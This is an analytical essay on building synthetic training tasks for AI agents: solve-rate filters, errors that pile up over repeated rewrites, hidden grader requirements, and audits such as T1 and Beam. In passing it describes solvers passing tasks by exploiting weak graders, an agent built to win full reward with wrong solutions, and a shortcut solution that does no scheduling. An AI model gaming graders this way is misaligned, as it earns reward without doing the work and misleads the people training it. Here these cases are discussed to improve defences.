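One of the nine methods the writing model can use to make a task harder is to deliberately include an ambiguity that the solver must resolve by looking things up. This is reasonable in principle, because people do give vague instructions and a good assistant checks the facts. But if the database contains nothing that resolves the ambiguity, the task is broken, and it can have the same solve rate as a task that is hard but solvable.

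### What a solve rate of zero can mean

The *Beam Model Technical Report* is more concerned with low solve rates. For terminal tasks, it describes discarding any task that a strong model fails to solve within *k* attempts, in addition to other checks, including one that the reference solution passes five times out of five. The report adds live attempts because a reference solution may not follow the route an agent would take, and it can conceal a fundamental problem with the environment. The report acknowledges that repeated failure doesn't prove a task impossible or badly specified, and defends the rule only as a practical one.

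This is a sensible choice for a laboratory with several million candidate tasks and room for about one million. But the rule also removes sound tasks. If the strong model would solve a task 2% of the time, it has an 85% chance of failing all eight attempts, and a 27% chance of failing all 64.

In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, five times on 1,023 maths problems. Of the hard problems, 218 earned no reward in at least one of the five runs. When the researchers later gave a model 128 attempts at each of these, it solved 116 of them at least once. They also tested whether repeated measurements would identify the same problems as having solve rates of 10% or less. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, the lists from two measurements had an overlap of only 0.63 to 0.73, where 1 would mean identical lists.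 They estimate that an overlap of 0.90 would take 242 attempts per problem, far more than most pipelines use.

The same is true of larger models. Lu and colleagues took about 1,250 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed eight times out of eight, and the model solved 9.5% of them just by trying again. In a test on 98 hard problems, they gave the model one easier problem with its worked solution as an example. It solved 78 of the 98 at least once, with an average accuracy of 46.9%. Another model had already solved each of these problems, so they were difficult rather than broken. Lu and colleagues use such problems as seeds for easier ones, which gets some use out of tasks that a filter would have thrown away.

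For terminal tasks, the best evidence comes from Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* They went through the records of 639 tasks that contributors had submitted to a benchmark of command-line work. Agents had never honestly passed 125 of them. These divided as follows:

- 78 had a reference solution that passed, with no sign of the other problems below;
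- 14 had a reference solution that failed;
- 8 failed mostly because of technical problems with the infrastructure;
- 4 could be passed only by exploiting the grader;
- 21 lacked enough evidence to decide.

Two of the tasks had a solve rate of zero for different reasons. On one, agents made 33 attempts and typically wrote about 275,000 tokens before failing, while the reference solution passed. On the other, all 18 attempts crashed before the agent had done any real work.

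A developer who discarded all 125 tasks would remove 26 with an identified fault, but also 78 that appear sound, three times as many. Among machine-made rewrites with a zero solve rate, the ratio of sound to faulty tasks would probably be lower, because people submitted these 125 tasks to a benchmark meant to be very hard.

The 78 may not all be sound either. For 53 of them, the records include only one run of the reference solution, and Lue Chee Lip and colleagues do not claim that the graders are complete or that the tasks are hard for the intended reason. An audit in *ProbeAgent* (2026) found nine environments that every tested agent had failed, and all nine accepted their reference solutions. But in a random sample of 20 environments from the same collection, 6 had either a wrong expected value or an ambiguous output format. Some graders required exact spacing around separators or a particular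 order of fields that the instruction never mentioned. A reference solution written to match such a grader would pass every time.

### Which faults each rule removes

The three rules remove different tasks, although none of them reliably removes an added assumption:

| Rule | Added assumption | Lost solvability | Changed reward | Sound tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DéjàQ: prefer high learnability | Removed only if attempts rarely match the key; an even split gets the top score | Removed if no attempt passes | Removed if the grader passes or fails nearly everything | Those the current model almost never solves, and those it has mastered |
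| General Agent: a target band for each tier | May fit any band | Left to the replay of the reference solution, since the lowest band reaches zero | Kept if the resulting pass rate fits the tier | Few very hard ones, if the lowest band really includes zero |
| Beam: discard what a strong model never solves | Removed only if the strong model never matches the grader | Removed unless a solver can pass without doing the task | Removed only if the grader rejects every attempt | Any that the strong model fails *k* times in a row |

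A changed reward can also hide the fact that a task has become impossible. If the grader is weak, an impossible task has a positive solve rate as soon as one attempt exploits a loophole, so it looks hard but possible. Beam's developers therefore have a model inspect successful attempts for cheating, and they run a separate filter for exploitable tasks.

Comparing two models gives more information than a single solve rate. Beam's developers discard any maths or science question that a strong model solves less often than a weak one, because its answer key is more likely to be wrong. The same rule would have flagged the spa task in the second-hardest tier, which GPT-5-mini solves 35% of the time and GLM-5.1 only 10%. GLM-5.1 is the stronger model in that tier, averaging 86.3% across all tasks to GPT-5-mini's 40.7%. When the stronger model does so much worse on one task than on the rest, there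 is good reason to reread that task's instruction. Prime Intellect instead present GLM-5.1's lower scores in the harder spa tiers as a sign that the difficulty carries over to stronger models.

The comparison would miss a task whose wording splits both models' answers evenly, since both would score about 50%. It also requires a model that is clearly stronger than the one in training. *X-Coder* (2026) uses GPT-5-High in this role for synthetic programming tasks, and treats the tasks it fails worst as likely to be ambiguous, unsolvable or mislabelled. GPT-5-High passed fewer than a fifth of the test cases on 3.07% of the tasks, compared with 13.12% for the weaker R1-0528. A stronger model could therefore make progress on most of the tasks in R1-0528's lowest group, and a filter based on R1-0528 would have discarded them along with the broken ones.

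Beam's developers also look for the cause of a failure directly. For software tasks, they have models investigate groups of attempts that all failed, to determine whether the task was difficult, underspecified or broken, or whether the grading had failed. Another model looks for instructions that allow several reasonable solutions when the grader accepts only some of them. Where practical, it writes an alternative solution and runs it. If the grader rejects a program that does what the instruction asked, the fault is in the task, whatever its solve rate. In the maths and science data, the developers found questions that a model could sometimes get right by assuming something the question didn't state, and removed them because they made the rewards noisy. They repaired some physics questions by specifying the constants, units and precision, because a solver who uses 9.8 m/s² for gravity may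 get a slightly different answer from one who uses 9.81.

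## Do errors accumulate over repeated rewrites?

No filter removes every faulty task, and a fault that gets through can spread if the pipeline rewrites that task again. If a model moved the rewritten fog bank problem to a new setting and changed nothing else, the new version would keep both the ambiguous phrase "decreases uniformly" and the answer of 384 minutes. The share of faulty tasks should therefore grow with *depth*, the number of successive rewrites between a task and its seed.

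Suppose that each rewrite spoils a sound task with probability *e*, and that no later rewrite repairs it. After *d* rewrites, the spoiled share is

$$1 - (1-e)^d$$

If *e* is 5%, the share of spoiled tasks is 40% after 10 rewrites and 54% after 15. If checks catch nine in ten of the new errors, *e* falls to about 0.5%, and the share after 15 rewrites is about 7%. Checks slow the growth, but enough rewrites will still spoil almost every task.

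If each rewrite also has a probability *r* of repairing a faulty task, the faulty share levels off at *e*/(*e* + *r*) instead of continuing to grow. With *e* at 5% and *r* at 10%, it levels off at a third.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports on a similar process, in which a small model, Gemma 3 4B, revised its own solutions to 100 logic puzzles. One round of revision made 12 of the 59 correct solutions wrong and 27 of the 41 wrong solutions correct. If those rates held in every round, the share of wrong solutions would settle at about 24%. This is only an analogy, because the model was revising to correct its work, whereas a rewriting model changes a task to make it harder. For the smaller Gemma 3 1B, harmful changes were nearly as common as helpful ones.

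Research on repeated rewriting of ordinary text has produced mixed results. According to *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), when language models rewrite a text one after another, properties such as its toxicity and difficulty tend to settle at fixed levels. Repeated translation, however, distorts a text more as the chain of translations gets longer.

### Ten rewrites in a row

Röpke and colleagues tested the effect of depth by having a model rewrite each of 200 seeds ten times in a chain, with no selection. GPT-5-mini again judged the results, and the invalid share did not rise significantly with depth.

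Their measure makes a rise harder to see. For each depth, they report the share of invalid problems among all those at that depth *or deeper*, so the figure for depth 1 averages all ten steps. If every rewrite made 5% of the valid problems invalid, this measure would rise from about 24% to 40%, although the true share would have risen from 5% to 40%. They would probably have noticed that rise, since the margin of error with 200 problems at depth 10 is about 7 points. If every rewrite made only 1% invalid, the measure would rise from about 5% to 10%, which they could easily have missed. The result is therefore evidence only against fast accumulation.

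Some chains also end early because the model produces something the program can't use, such as badly formed JSON (a structured text format). Röpke and colleagues acknowledge that this lowers the measured invalid share at greater depths. Suppose 30 of 100 problems are invalid, and the next step ends the chains of 10 invalid problems but only 2 sound ones. Then 20 of the remaining 88 are invalid, so the share falls from 30% to 23% even though the model hasn't repaired any problems. Such losses could offset new errors and keep the measured share flat. How much they matter depends on how many chains ended early and whether chains with invalid problems were more likely to end.

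How often later rewrites repair an error also depends on which rewriting operators the model used. The setting operator keeps the parent's answer, so if the model accidentally changes a number, the answer becomes wrong. In the next rewrite, the model is told to preserve every quantity, so it will probably preserve the wrong number too. Repairs should therefore be rare, and the simple formula should be close to right.

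If so, a flat curve means either that the model added few new errors after the early steps or that broken chains dropped out. The first explanation is plausible. Changing the story doesn't make a problem longer or more complex, so the tenth rewrite should be about as easy to get right as the first. Errors may also be concentrated in certain seeds. If a model spoils a fifth of the seeds on the first rewrite and never spoils the rest, the invalid share is 20% at every depth.

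The symbolic operator can fix more errors because it has the model work out a new answer. In DéjàQ's training runs with all three operators, 60% of rewrites used this operator. At that rate, a wrong answer would last through three more rewrites only about 6% of the time. But the prompt also supplies the parent's answer and asks the model to explain why it is correct, so a wrong answer could mislead the next rewrite. Working out a new answer also doesn't fix ambiguous wording that the model keeps.

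These problems were short, and many of the rewrites didn't change the reasoning needed to solve them. Errors should be more likely to accumulate when every round adds work to the task.

### Fifteen rounds of terminal tasks

RST, the method that extends a terminal task's reference solution before writing the instruction, adds work to the task in every round. Li and colleagues ran it for fifteen rounds and produced 37,484 tasks, 2,820 of them in the first round. Each later round rewrote only tasks from the round before, so a task from round 15 has been rewritten fifteen times.

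| | Round 1 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that pass validation, per 1,000 seed attempts | 551.6 | 530.0 |
| Candidates that pass validation | 77.5% | 78.0% |
| Median length of reference solution | 67 lines | 374 lines |
| Median number of commands | 40 | 244 |
| Median number of checks in the grader | 17 | 57 |
| Median length of instruction | 85 words | 122 words |
| Tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro solves at least once in four attempts (pass@4) | 90% | 2.5% |
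| Its mean partial credit (share of checks passed) | 0.970 | 0.170 |

The share of candidates that passed stayed between 74.5% and 81.5% throughout, which is good evidence that the pipeline wasn't breaking down. If damage to the parents had made them harder to extend, more of their children should have failed, especially with solutions more than five times as long.

But as in the two-by-two pilot, the pass rate can't show faults that don't make the reference solution fail. Suppose each round adds a hidden requirement to 5% of the tasks, and the reference solutions meet it. The pass rate would stay at 78% while the share of tasks with a hidden requirement rose to 54%. If each round added one to only 0.1% of the tasks, the pass rate would still be 78%, but the share would be 1.5%.

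Validating the whole task again in every round helps only if a later check can catch what an earlier one missed. If each round's check had an independent 90% chance of catching each faulty task, including those with inherited faults, the faulty share in the 5% example would level off at about 0.6% instead of reaching 7%. Checks with some randomness, such as a new solver's attempt, may work a little like this. But a reference solution that meets a hidden requirement will keep meeting it as long as later rewrites leave that part of the solution alone.

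The pass rate also can't measure how far a task has moved from its seed, because the test doesn't use the seed. By round 5 of the lineage that began with running a comparison tool on fixed pairs of files, the solver had to diagnose and repair a faulty configuration. By round 15, it also had to repair data files and pass the project's own tests. Each step is a reasonable extension of the one before, but together they turn a short exercise in running a tool into a repair task.

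### Why the later tasks are harder

Li and colleagues conclude from the fall in pass@4 that the later tasks have "genuinely greater task difficulty". They used the same solver and settings in every round, so the fall must come from the tasks, but hidden requirements in the tasks would also lower the scores. In *EvolMathEval* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 scored 10.84% on easy maths problems that had gone through a second round of rewriting, compared with 23.46% on problems classed as hard after one round. The paper similarly attributes the low score to greater complexity, though faulty problems would lower it too.

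For RST, a rough calculation supports the claim of real difficulty. If all the tasks in round 1 were equally hard, a 90% chance of success within four attempts would mean about a 43.8% chance on each attempt. Suppose that a solver needs 40 commands, as in the median reference solution, and has the same chance of getting each one right. That chance is about 98%. With 244 commands, the chance of getting them all right is

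$$0.438^{244/40} \approx 0.0065$$

which gives a 2.6% chance of at least one success in four attempts. Li and colleagues measured 2.5%. Such a close match is partly luck, because commands are neither independent nor equally hard, and a solver can often correct a mistake. But it shows that length alone could plausibly explain the whole fall.

It also makes sense that DeepSeek-V4-Pro fails tasks it wrote itself, because the writer only has to make a small extension to a solution that already works, while the solver has to produce the whole solution. In round 15, the median rewrite added 22 lines. GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, solved some of the late tasks in attempts of more than 100 steps, so at least those tasks are long and can be solved without seeing the reference solution.

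Failed attempts earned much less partial credit in round 15 than in round 1. The average share of the grader's checks they passed fell from 78% to 16%, and the proportion of them that passed at least three quarters of the checks fell from 86.4% to 1.2%. If the typical late task were fair apart from one minor hidden requirement, many attempts should have narrowly failed. Very few did, so such requirements can't be the main reason late attempts failed. But a hidden requirement near the start of a task, such as an unstated file name that later steps rely on, could make most of the checks fail at once. An early mistake in a long but fair task could do the same.

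Later tasks also have more room for hidden requirements. The median instruction has about five words per grader check in round 1 and about two in round 15, so solvers have to find more of what they need in the workspace. This difficulty can be fair, but only if the information is there and solvers have reason to look for it. In Li and colleagues' own measurements, instructions and graders matched better in later rounds, which would favour their interpretation if those measurements are sound.

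Li and colleagues also describe a tool that could help settle the question by making five versions of a task with the same environment and reference solution. The instructions range from one that gives only a broad goal to one that states nearly every condition for passing. If a solver did much better on round-15 tasks when the instruction stated nearly everything, missing information would explain much of the fall in scores. If its scores barely changed, the tasks would probably be hard for good reasons. They don't report this comparison across rounds.

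### What the reviewers' scores show

The DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewers that compared instruction-first with solution-first tasks also scored tasks from four of the rounds. Li and colleagues call the average score across the same seven qualities "release readiness". It fell from 4.796 out of 5 in round 1 to 4.711 in round 5, 4.651 in round 10 and 4.629 in round 15. Over the same rounds, the reviewers' score for how useful a task would be for training rose from 4.325 to 4.850.

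The readiness scores are averages for the best tasks only: the top 40 from round 1, 20 from round 5, 17 from round 10 and 10 from round 15. Li and colleagues used fewer tasks from later rounds because fewer qualified. Picking the top 10 is usually more selective than picking the top 40, so readiness could have declined more among typical tasks than in these averages, which fell gently. The drop in the number of qualifying tasks may be more worrying than the drop in scores.

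However, the whole decline could be noise. The solution-first tasks in the earlier comparison came from a single rewrite of the original seeds, almost exactly how RST made its round-1 tasks, yet they averaged only 4.625. That is 0.171 below the round-1 average, a slightly larger gap than the fall of 0.167 between rounds 1 and 15.

The score for grader fairness is the most relevant to hidden requirements. It fell from 4.650 in round 1 to 4.176 in round 10, then rose to 4.450 in round 15. Li and colleagues suggest that the reviewers were stricter with more complex graders. The round 10 and round 15 scores are based on only 17 and 10 tasks, so they are weak evidence of a real drop or recovery.

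### Rewriting with feedback

Repeated rewriting can also increase the share of usable problems. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b write a coding problem inspired by a snippet of existing code. The same model, set to reason less, then attempted the problem 32 times. The model writing the problem received the pass rate and some of the successful and failed solutions, and revised the problem to make it harder or easier. The pipeline ran for six turns on each snippet, and in each turn the writing model received only the previous version of the problem.

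After filtering, this produced about four times as many viable problems as the same number of independent attempts from each snippet. The writer could correct formatting errors and make overly difficult problems easier, so *r* in the earlier formula was well above zero. The pipeline also ran each new program to produce the expected outputs, so a wrong output from one turn couldn't carry over into the next.

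But "viable" mostly means well formed and neither too easy nor too hard. One of Sancaktar and colleagues' examples shows a fault that this feedback can miss. The writer produced a program that checks whether a set of jobs can be ordered to meet every deadline. A formatting error left out the description, so the solver presumably had only sample inputs and outputs to work from, yet it passed all eight recorded attempts.

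But the two successful solutions in the example don't schedule anything. One just adds up the running times and checks that the total is within the time limit. It passes because the correct output is "True" for all five inputs, so a program that always returned "True" would also pass.

The feedback states that the description is missing, which is easy to fix, and reports a 100% pass rate, which the writer is supposed to treat as a sign that the problem is too easy. The real fault is that the inputs don't test the scheduling. The writer could notice this from the two solutions, but the pass rate would mislead it. The solver passed 62.5% of its attempts at the next version, a rate that would look acceptable whether or not the writer had fixed the inputs.

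### Limiting what a task inherits

A developer can limit the accumulation of errors by rewriting deep tasks (those already rewritten many times) less often, as Röpke and colleagues do in DéjàQ. If each rewrite spoils 5% of sound tasks, a task has about a 14% chance of being faulty after 3 rewrites and a 40% chance after 10. However, the system also passes over deep tasks that are sound.

Putting clean seeds back into the archive, as DéjàQ also does, has much the same effect as repair, because it replaces some faulty problems with sound ones. If a system replaced a random 10% of its problems with clean seeds in every round, and each round of rewriting spoiled 5% of the sound ones, the faulty share would level off at a little under a third. That is still high, so reintroducing seeds works best when the error rate is already low.

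In its standard configuration, RST instead picks 1,000 parents for each round and caps each lineage by allowing at most four descendants from one parent, though it relaxes this cap if too few tasks qualify. It also penalizes tasks that needed repeated repairs. The cap stops one bad task from dominating the dataset, but it doesn't slow the build-up of errors within each lineage. If every lineage has a 5% chance of picking up a fault each round, about 54% of the tasks will be faulty by round 15, however evenly the pipeline picks parents.

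The order of the rewrites can help too. *AutoEvoEval* (2025), a framework for rewriting test questions, saves some of the more disruptive changes for the final round, such as splitting a multiple-choice question into several true-or-false ones, so that no later rewrite builds on them. It also checks in every round that each question is still solvable and updates its answer if necessary.

Limits on depth would hurt RST more than DéjàQ. DéjàQ needs problems that its current model solves about half the time, and a shallow rewrite can often produce one. RST builds long tasks by adding a little work in each round, so a strong penalty on depth or a steady supply of fresh seeds would remove many of the tasks it is meant to produce. A developer who wants tasks that long has to find the faults inherited from earlier rounds. One way would be to sample tasks from each round and have a capable solver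 try them with and without a full statement of what the grader checks. The developer could then investigate the tasks that the solver can't solve even with the statement and those that it solves only with it.

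## Does a passing reference solution show that the grader rewards what the instruction asks?

If a solver can pass a task only after reading a full list of the grader's checks, the task is missing something the solver needed. Many pipelines would still accept it because they mainly test for oracle validity, which requires the stored reference solution to pass the grader. But whoever wrote that solution knew what the grader would check, so the run can't show that a solver can find out everything the grader checks, a property called contract validity.

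### A task with one kind of validity

Suppose a workspace contains a log of login attempts. The instruction is to count the failed logins for each user, leave out service accounts (accounts that belong to programs), and save the counts as a JSON file in the folder `/app`. The reference solution saves them as `failed_logins.json`. The grader opens that file and compares the counts with the correct ones.

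The reference solution passes every time, so the task has oracle validity. But neither the instruction nor the workspace gives the file name the grader checks for, and a solver that saves the same numbers in a file called `counts.json` gets no reward. Running the reference solution more times wouldn't expose the problem, because it always uses the right name.

The same task can also have the opposite fault, a stated requirement that no check enforces. If no service account appears among the failed logins in this log, the correct counts are the same with or without the exclusion, so a solver that ignores it gets the same reward. Contract validity doesn't rule out this fault, because it only limits what the grader may check.

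Together, the two faults can make the grader score a careless solver above a careful one, even though the reference solution passes. A careful solver that excludes service accounts but saves the file as `counts.json` scores 0, while a careless one that skips the exclusion but happens to choose `failed_logins.json` scores 1.

### How RST decides what to tell the solver

RST, the pipeline that extends a terminal task's solution before writing its instruction, has rules meant to prevent hidden requirements. For every condition that can change the reward, Li and colleagues want the pipeline to establish whether the solver could know it in advance:

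- If no public source contains the condition, the instruction must state it.
- If a README, configuration file or similar document contains it, the instruction can point to that document.
- The instruction must name any secondary file that the solver has to produce, but the details of its format can stay in the workspace.
- A check that only rejects placeholders, stale outputs or hard-coded answers needs no mention.

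These are good rules, and the first would have put `failed_logins.json` in the instruction. But the prompt for writing instructions also limits full file paths to about three and, if the list of required details is long, tells the model to favour the main output over secondary ones. The instruction could therefore omit a secondary file even though the third rule requires its name.

The plan behind each task adds to the number of details that have to fit. It must include at least four kinds of check:

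- the solver found and used the relevant evidence;
- an intermediate file or state is valid;
- the final result meets the goal;
- the output is not a placeholder or a shortcut.

Someone who wants login counts cares mainly about the final result. If neither the instruction nor a document in the workspace asks for an intermediate file, a solver could produce the right counts with a single command and still fail the second check because it didn't leave that file behind.

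These supporting checks matter more when the reward counts them. *T1* trains on 15,000 RST tasks and adds one twentieth of a point for each check that passes. Its developers chose this reward because the model rarely completed a whole task, and a pass-or-fail score would have given it almost nothing to learn from. The median task reports four checks. If those are the four in the plan, a solver could earn 0.15 for everything except the final result and only 0.05 more for getting that right. (RST's own counts are much higher, probably because they include every individual assertion inside these checks.)

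It is also unclear how thoroughly RST enforces its rules. A program confirms that any evidence the plan calls discoverable is in the workspace. But the login task would pass the mechanical check for missing files, since its solution and grader use the same name. To find the omission, a model has to compare the grader with what the solver can see. RST includes this comparison, but the model that performs it also wrote the task.

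Li and colleagues require such a comparison before accepting a task. However, they describe most tasks in their reinforcement-learning pool only as having passed the reference run, so we can't tell how many also passed a separate check for hidden requirements.

### What RST's alignment figures measure

Li and colleagues also measured how well instructions and graders matched, and found a large improvement over the fifteen rounds:

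| | Round 1 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a task's stated requirements that its checks reflect | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Weakly grounded tasks | 32.8% | 1.2% |
| Strongly grounded tasks | 14.3% | 38.0% |
| "Hidden-check protection" | 38.2% | 63.5% |
| "Short-instruction risk" | 41.6% | 7.5% |

They conclude that later tasks are better specified and that scores reflect the public instruction more faithfully. The first three rows support only part of this, because they match requirements in the instruction to checks, which reveals only the requirements that no check enforces. To find hidden requirements, which are checked but never stated, one would have to start from the checks and look for matching statements in the instruction.

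The login task's instruction, for example, has four requirements: count the failed logins for each user, leave out service accounts, use JSON, and save the file in `/app`. The grader enforces all but the second, so the task scores 0.75, well above the round-15 median. The missing file name doesn't affect this score, although a careful solver can lose the whole reward because of it.

A median of 0.57 means that in half the tasks, at least 43% of the stated requirements have no matching check. In a task with seven requirements, that would typically leave three unchecked. A solver that meets only the four checked requirements then earns the same reward as one that meets all seven.

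The median grader has more than three times as many checks in round 15 as in round 1, but median coverage rose by only 15 points. Most of the new checks must therefore test the same requirements in more detail, or test things the instruction doesn't list. Testing unlisted things is fair only if the workspace supplies the missing information.

The last two rows seem closer to the problem of hidden requirements, but Li and colleagues don't define either measure precisely. They also don't give the cut-offs for "weakly" and "strongly" grounded. Even if the 63.5% protection figure is accurate, more than a third of round-15 tasks lack that protection. The fall in short-instruction risk may partly reflect length alone, since instructions grew longer over the rounds.

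However, their own model reviewers scored the match between instruction and grader slightly lower in later rounds. Among the highest-ranked tasks, the average fell from 4.938 out of 5 in round 1 to 4.775, 4.735 and 4.700 in rounds 5, 10 and 15. The later averages cover very few tasks, so the decline may be noise, but the scores don't confirm the improvement in the table.

The same reviewers gave the graders' coverage at least 4.8 out of 5 in every round they examined. That is hard to reconcile with a typical grader that leaves nearly half of the instruction unchecked. Perhaps the best tasks are much better than the typical one, or the reviewers are lenient. The automatic measure may also miss matches, for example by counting "work in `/app`" as unenforced when the grader checks for a file there. Because we don't know how Li and colleagues counted requirements, the figures are better evidence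 of a trend than of how many requirements go unenforced.

### The T1 audit

The developers of *T1* didn't treat a passing reference solution as sufficient. They had DeepSeek-V4-Pro audit RST tasks before training on them, and gave a weight to each of eight qualities:

- the match between instruction and grader (20%);
- the grader's fairness (15%) and coverage (10%);
- the solution's correctness (15%) and reasonableness (10%);
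- two qualities of the instruction, together worth 20% (probably its clarity and whether it is self-contained, the two that RST's reviewers scored);
- the task's value for training (10%).

A task also has to reach a minimum score on every quality except training value. The auditor rejects it outright if it has a hidden requirement, leaks the tests, allows a shortcut to the solution, or has a grader too weak to establish that the solver met the goal. The last three flaws make a task too easy to pass without doing the work, and a reference solution that does the work properly would pass despite them.

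On its first reading, the auditor accepted 5,902 tasks, classed 3,251 as borderline and rejected 5,847. The tasks had already been through a stage that included executable validation, so in principle their reference solutions all worked. If the verdicts are roughly right, about two in five tasks with a working solution were still unfit for training.

The exact rejection rate is open to doubt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the RST tasks as well as auditing them, so it may have missed flaws that it introduced. It may also have rejected sound tasks, and the developers' description of the selection mentions no human review of its verdicts. The audit is also not independent, because all seven *T1* authors co-wrote the RST paper. However, they had little to gain from exaggerating the faults in their own tasks, which makes the high rejection rate somewhat more credible.

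The numbers are also puzzling. The three groups add up to exactly 15,000, the size of the final training pool, although RST had produced more than twice as many tasks. The developers may have ranked the tasks first, kept the best 15,000, and then used the audit to find those that needed repair. If so, the rejection rate applies only to RST's better tasks, and the rate for the rest could be higher.

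It would also mean that at least 2,223 tasks stayed in the pool unrepaired despite a poor first verdict, since 9,098 were borderline or rejected and the developers repaired 6,875. Alternatively, they may have discarded the worst tasks and brought in others. A second audit followed the repairs, but the developers don't give its results alongside the first audit's, so the quality of the final pool remains uncertain.

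### Repairing only the instruction

*T1* repaired those 6,875 tasks by changing only the instruction. This takes little work, and it can't break the existing agreement between the solution and the grader. A model allowed to edit the grader might make a task pass by removing a check that matters.

Changing the instruction is also the right repair when it omits a file name. Someone who wants login counts doesn't care whether the file is called `failed_logins.json` or `counts.json`, so the instruction can state the name the grader checks for.

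Other mismatches affect the purpose of the task. Suppose some failures appear in the log as "Failed password" and others as "authentication failure", but the reference solution and grader count only the first kind. A solver that counts both follows the instruction but gets no reward. Repairing only the instruction would mean telling the solver to count lines that contain "Failed password".

The repaired task is consistent, and a second audit would probably pass it. But if the designer wanted to know which accounts were under attack, the new task serves that intent less well than the old one. The solver no longer has to work out what counts as a failed login, and the correct answer leaves out some of the attacks. Correcting the solution and grader instead would have preserved the task's purpose.

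The same method can remove a requirement that the grader doesn't enforce. Deleting the words about service accounts would raise the login task's coverage from three requirements out of four to three out of three without adding any checks. A pipeline that aims for high coverage could reach it by requiring less of the solver. *T1* doesn't break down the repairs by type, so we don't know how many were as harmless as adding a file name.

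Other teams allow repairs in more places. When RST finds that a solver couldn't know about a requirement, the preferred repair in its prompt is to add the information to a document in the workspace. *UI-Mate*, the Tencent report on agents that operate desktop software, allows changes to the starting environment, the reference end state or the grader, and to the instruction if the goal is ambiguous. Its pipeline then repeats all the earlier tests and reverses any change that fixes one problem but causes another.

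The *Beam Model Technical Report* also describes using a model to rewrite science questions from online forums so that the stored answer becomes the only correct one. The rewrite may not change what the question is about. If no such rewrite is possible, the model marks the question as beyond repair. A model then attempts each repaired question several times, and another step checks the attempts for signs that the stored answer is wrong, that a rejected answer is reasonable on another reading of the question, or that the grader treats equivalent answers differently.

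### Testing the grader with other results

Testing a grader on results other than the reference solution can reveal more about it. Beam's developers use the simplest version of this test for terminal tasks, requiring a script that does nothing to score 0 in all five attempts. This catches a grader that passes everything, but it misses the faults in the login task because a script that does nothing leaves no file for the grader to open.

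*UI-Mate* adds two more demanding tests, which require the grader to reject a plausible but wrong result and accept a legitimate alternative. The pipeline first breaks the grader's verdict down by requirement to show which parts passed or failed.

In the login task, the wrong result might include a service account in the counts, and the alternative might keep the right counts but rename the file. The grader would reject the renamed file, which exposes the missing file name. Testing the wrong counts would be less useful because this log has no service accounts among the failures, so a solver could ignore the exclusion without changing the counts. The grader would still reject a JSON file with a service account added, which would make the exclusion seem enforced. To find the fault, the test would have to add failed logins by service accounts to the log as well, or run a solution that skips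 the exclusion.

*UI-Mate* also has one model build the environment and reference result and another write the grader. The second model works from the task specification and doesn't see how the first reached its result. This should reduce the risk that the grader requires an arbitrary choice made in the reference solution. For example, if the specification doesn't give a file name, the second model has no particular name to copy. It still has to interpret the specification, however, so both models can make the same mistake.

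Beam's software tasks go through a comparable test of whether the grader is strong enough. Before looking at the hidden tests or the reference solution, a model lists the requirements it finds in the instruction and the starting code. For each one, it then looks for a check that would fail if a solution violated that requirement. It also tries to write incomplete solutions that pass. This order helps because a model that reads the tests first may treat whatever they cover as the whole task. On the login task, the model would list the exclusion before finding that nothing tested it.

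For terminal tasks, Beam's developers went further and built an agent whose goal was to earn full reward with a wrong or incomplete solution. They gave it a catalogue of known tricks and removed every task it exploited. This tests the grader under conditions closer to those of training, though when a task passes, it shows only that one agent failed to find a loophole. They also removed tasks when they saw new tricks during training.

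An exploit filter used alone could increase the share of tasks with hidden requirements. A grader that requires an unstated file name is hard to exploit, because an agent that doesn't know the name can't pass, even by cheating. The filter would keep a task with such a grader but might remove a fair task with one weak check. Beam's pipeline offsets this by also requiring a strong model to solve each terminal task, which removes tasks whose hidden requirements the model doesn't guess.

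### Checking without the reference solution

A reviewer that has seen the reference solution may not notice that the instruction omits something. For this reason, the software-task review described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* withholds the solution. The reviewer checks whether a solver could determine every tested requirement, whether the tests enforce the requested behaviour, and whether a trivial or incomplete solution could pass. Three separate model calls assess each question, and one valid objection from any of the nine calls is enough to reject the task.

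This rule rejects more faulty tasks than a single call would, but also more sound ones. If each call had an independent 50% chance of finding a given fault, three calls would find it 87.5% of the time. If each call also had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound task, nine calls would reject 37% of sound tasks. Beam's developers could accept such losses, but a team with a few thousand tasks might not be able to.

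*SKT* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that also uses a model to look for missing information. The pipeline builds tasks around *agent skills*, which are packages of instructions and tools that an agent can load for a particular kind of work. After the reference solution earns full credit in a clean workspace, a model checks that the instruction specifies the required file and where to save it, and that the solver has all the information it needs. The check on the required file targets almost exactly the fault in the login task. If the pipeline has to repair a task, it reruns the checks from the beginning to catch any new fault the repair introduced.

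Success by other solvers is further evidence. Tan and colleagues made 4,000 tasks and had four models attempt each one through two agent interfaces, which gave 32,000 combinations of task, model and interface. In 27,164 of them, or about 85%, at least one attempt earned full credit and used the required skills properly. If hidden requirements were common, solvers without the reference solution should have failed much more often. However, the models could retry within a fixed budget, so some may have guessed an unstated detail after several failures.

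High success rates don't show that the graders were strict enough, because a weak grader would produce them too. Tan and colleagues guard against one cause of misleadingly high rates by checking that the files don't reveal the answer. They also have a fixed model attempt each task five times, and send the task back for repair if three or more attempts earn full credit. The model's failures could come from real difficulty or from a flaw in the task.

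Their test of whether a task needs its skills is similarly ambiguous. The pipeline runs the task with and without the skill files and compares the scores. A large difference can mean that the skill helped, but it can also occur because the skill file is the only place that gives a required output format. In that case, even a solver that could do the rest of the work would score lower without the file. The task would be fair to a solver that has the file, but the difference in scores would partly measure access to a formatting rule.

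### Similar faults in human-written code

These problems can also arise in tasks that no model has rewritten. Beam's developers also build tasks from changes that people made to real software projects. Each task starts with the code from before the change and uses the change as the reference solution. The tests must fail on the old code and pass on the new code, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* treats this as insufficient, partly because the problem description may omit information an agent needs to pass the tests.

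OpenAI found the same fault in February 2026 when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark made from real software problems. It examined 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Those about 82 problems make up roughly 16% of the whole benchmark, and the problems OpenAI didn't examine may have similar faults.

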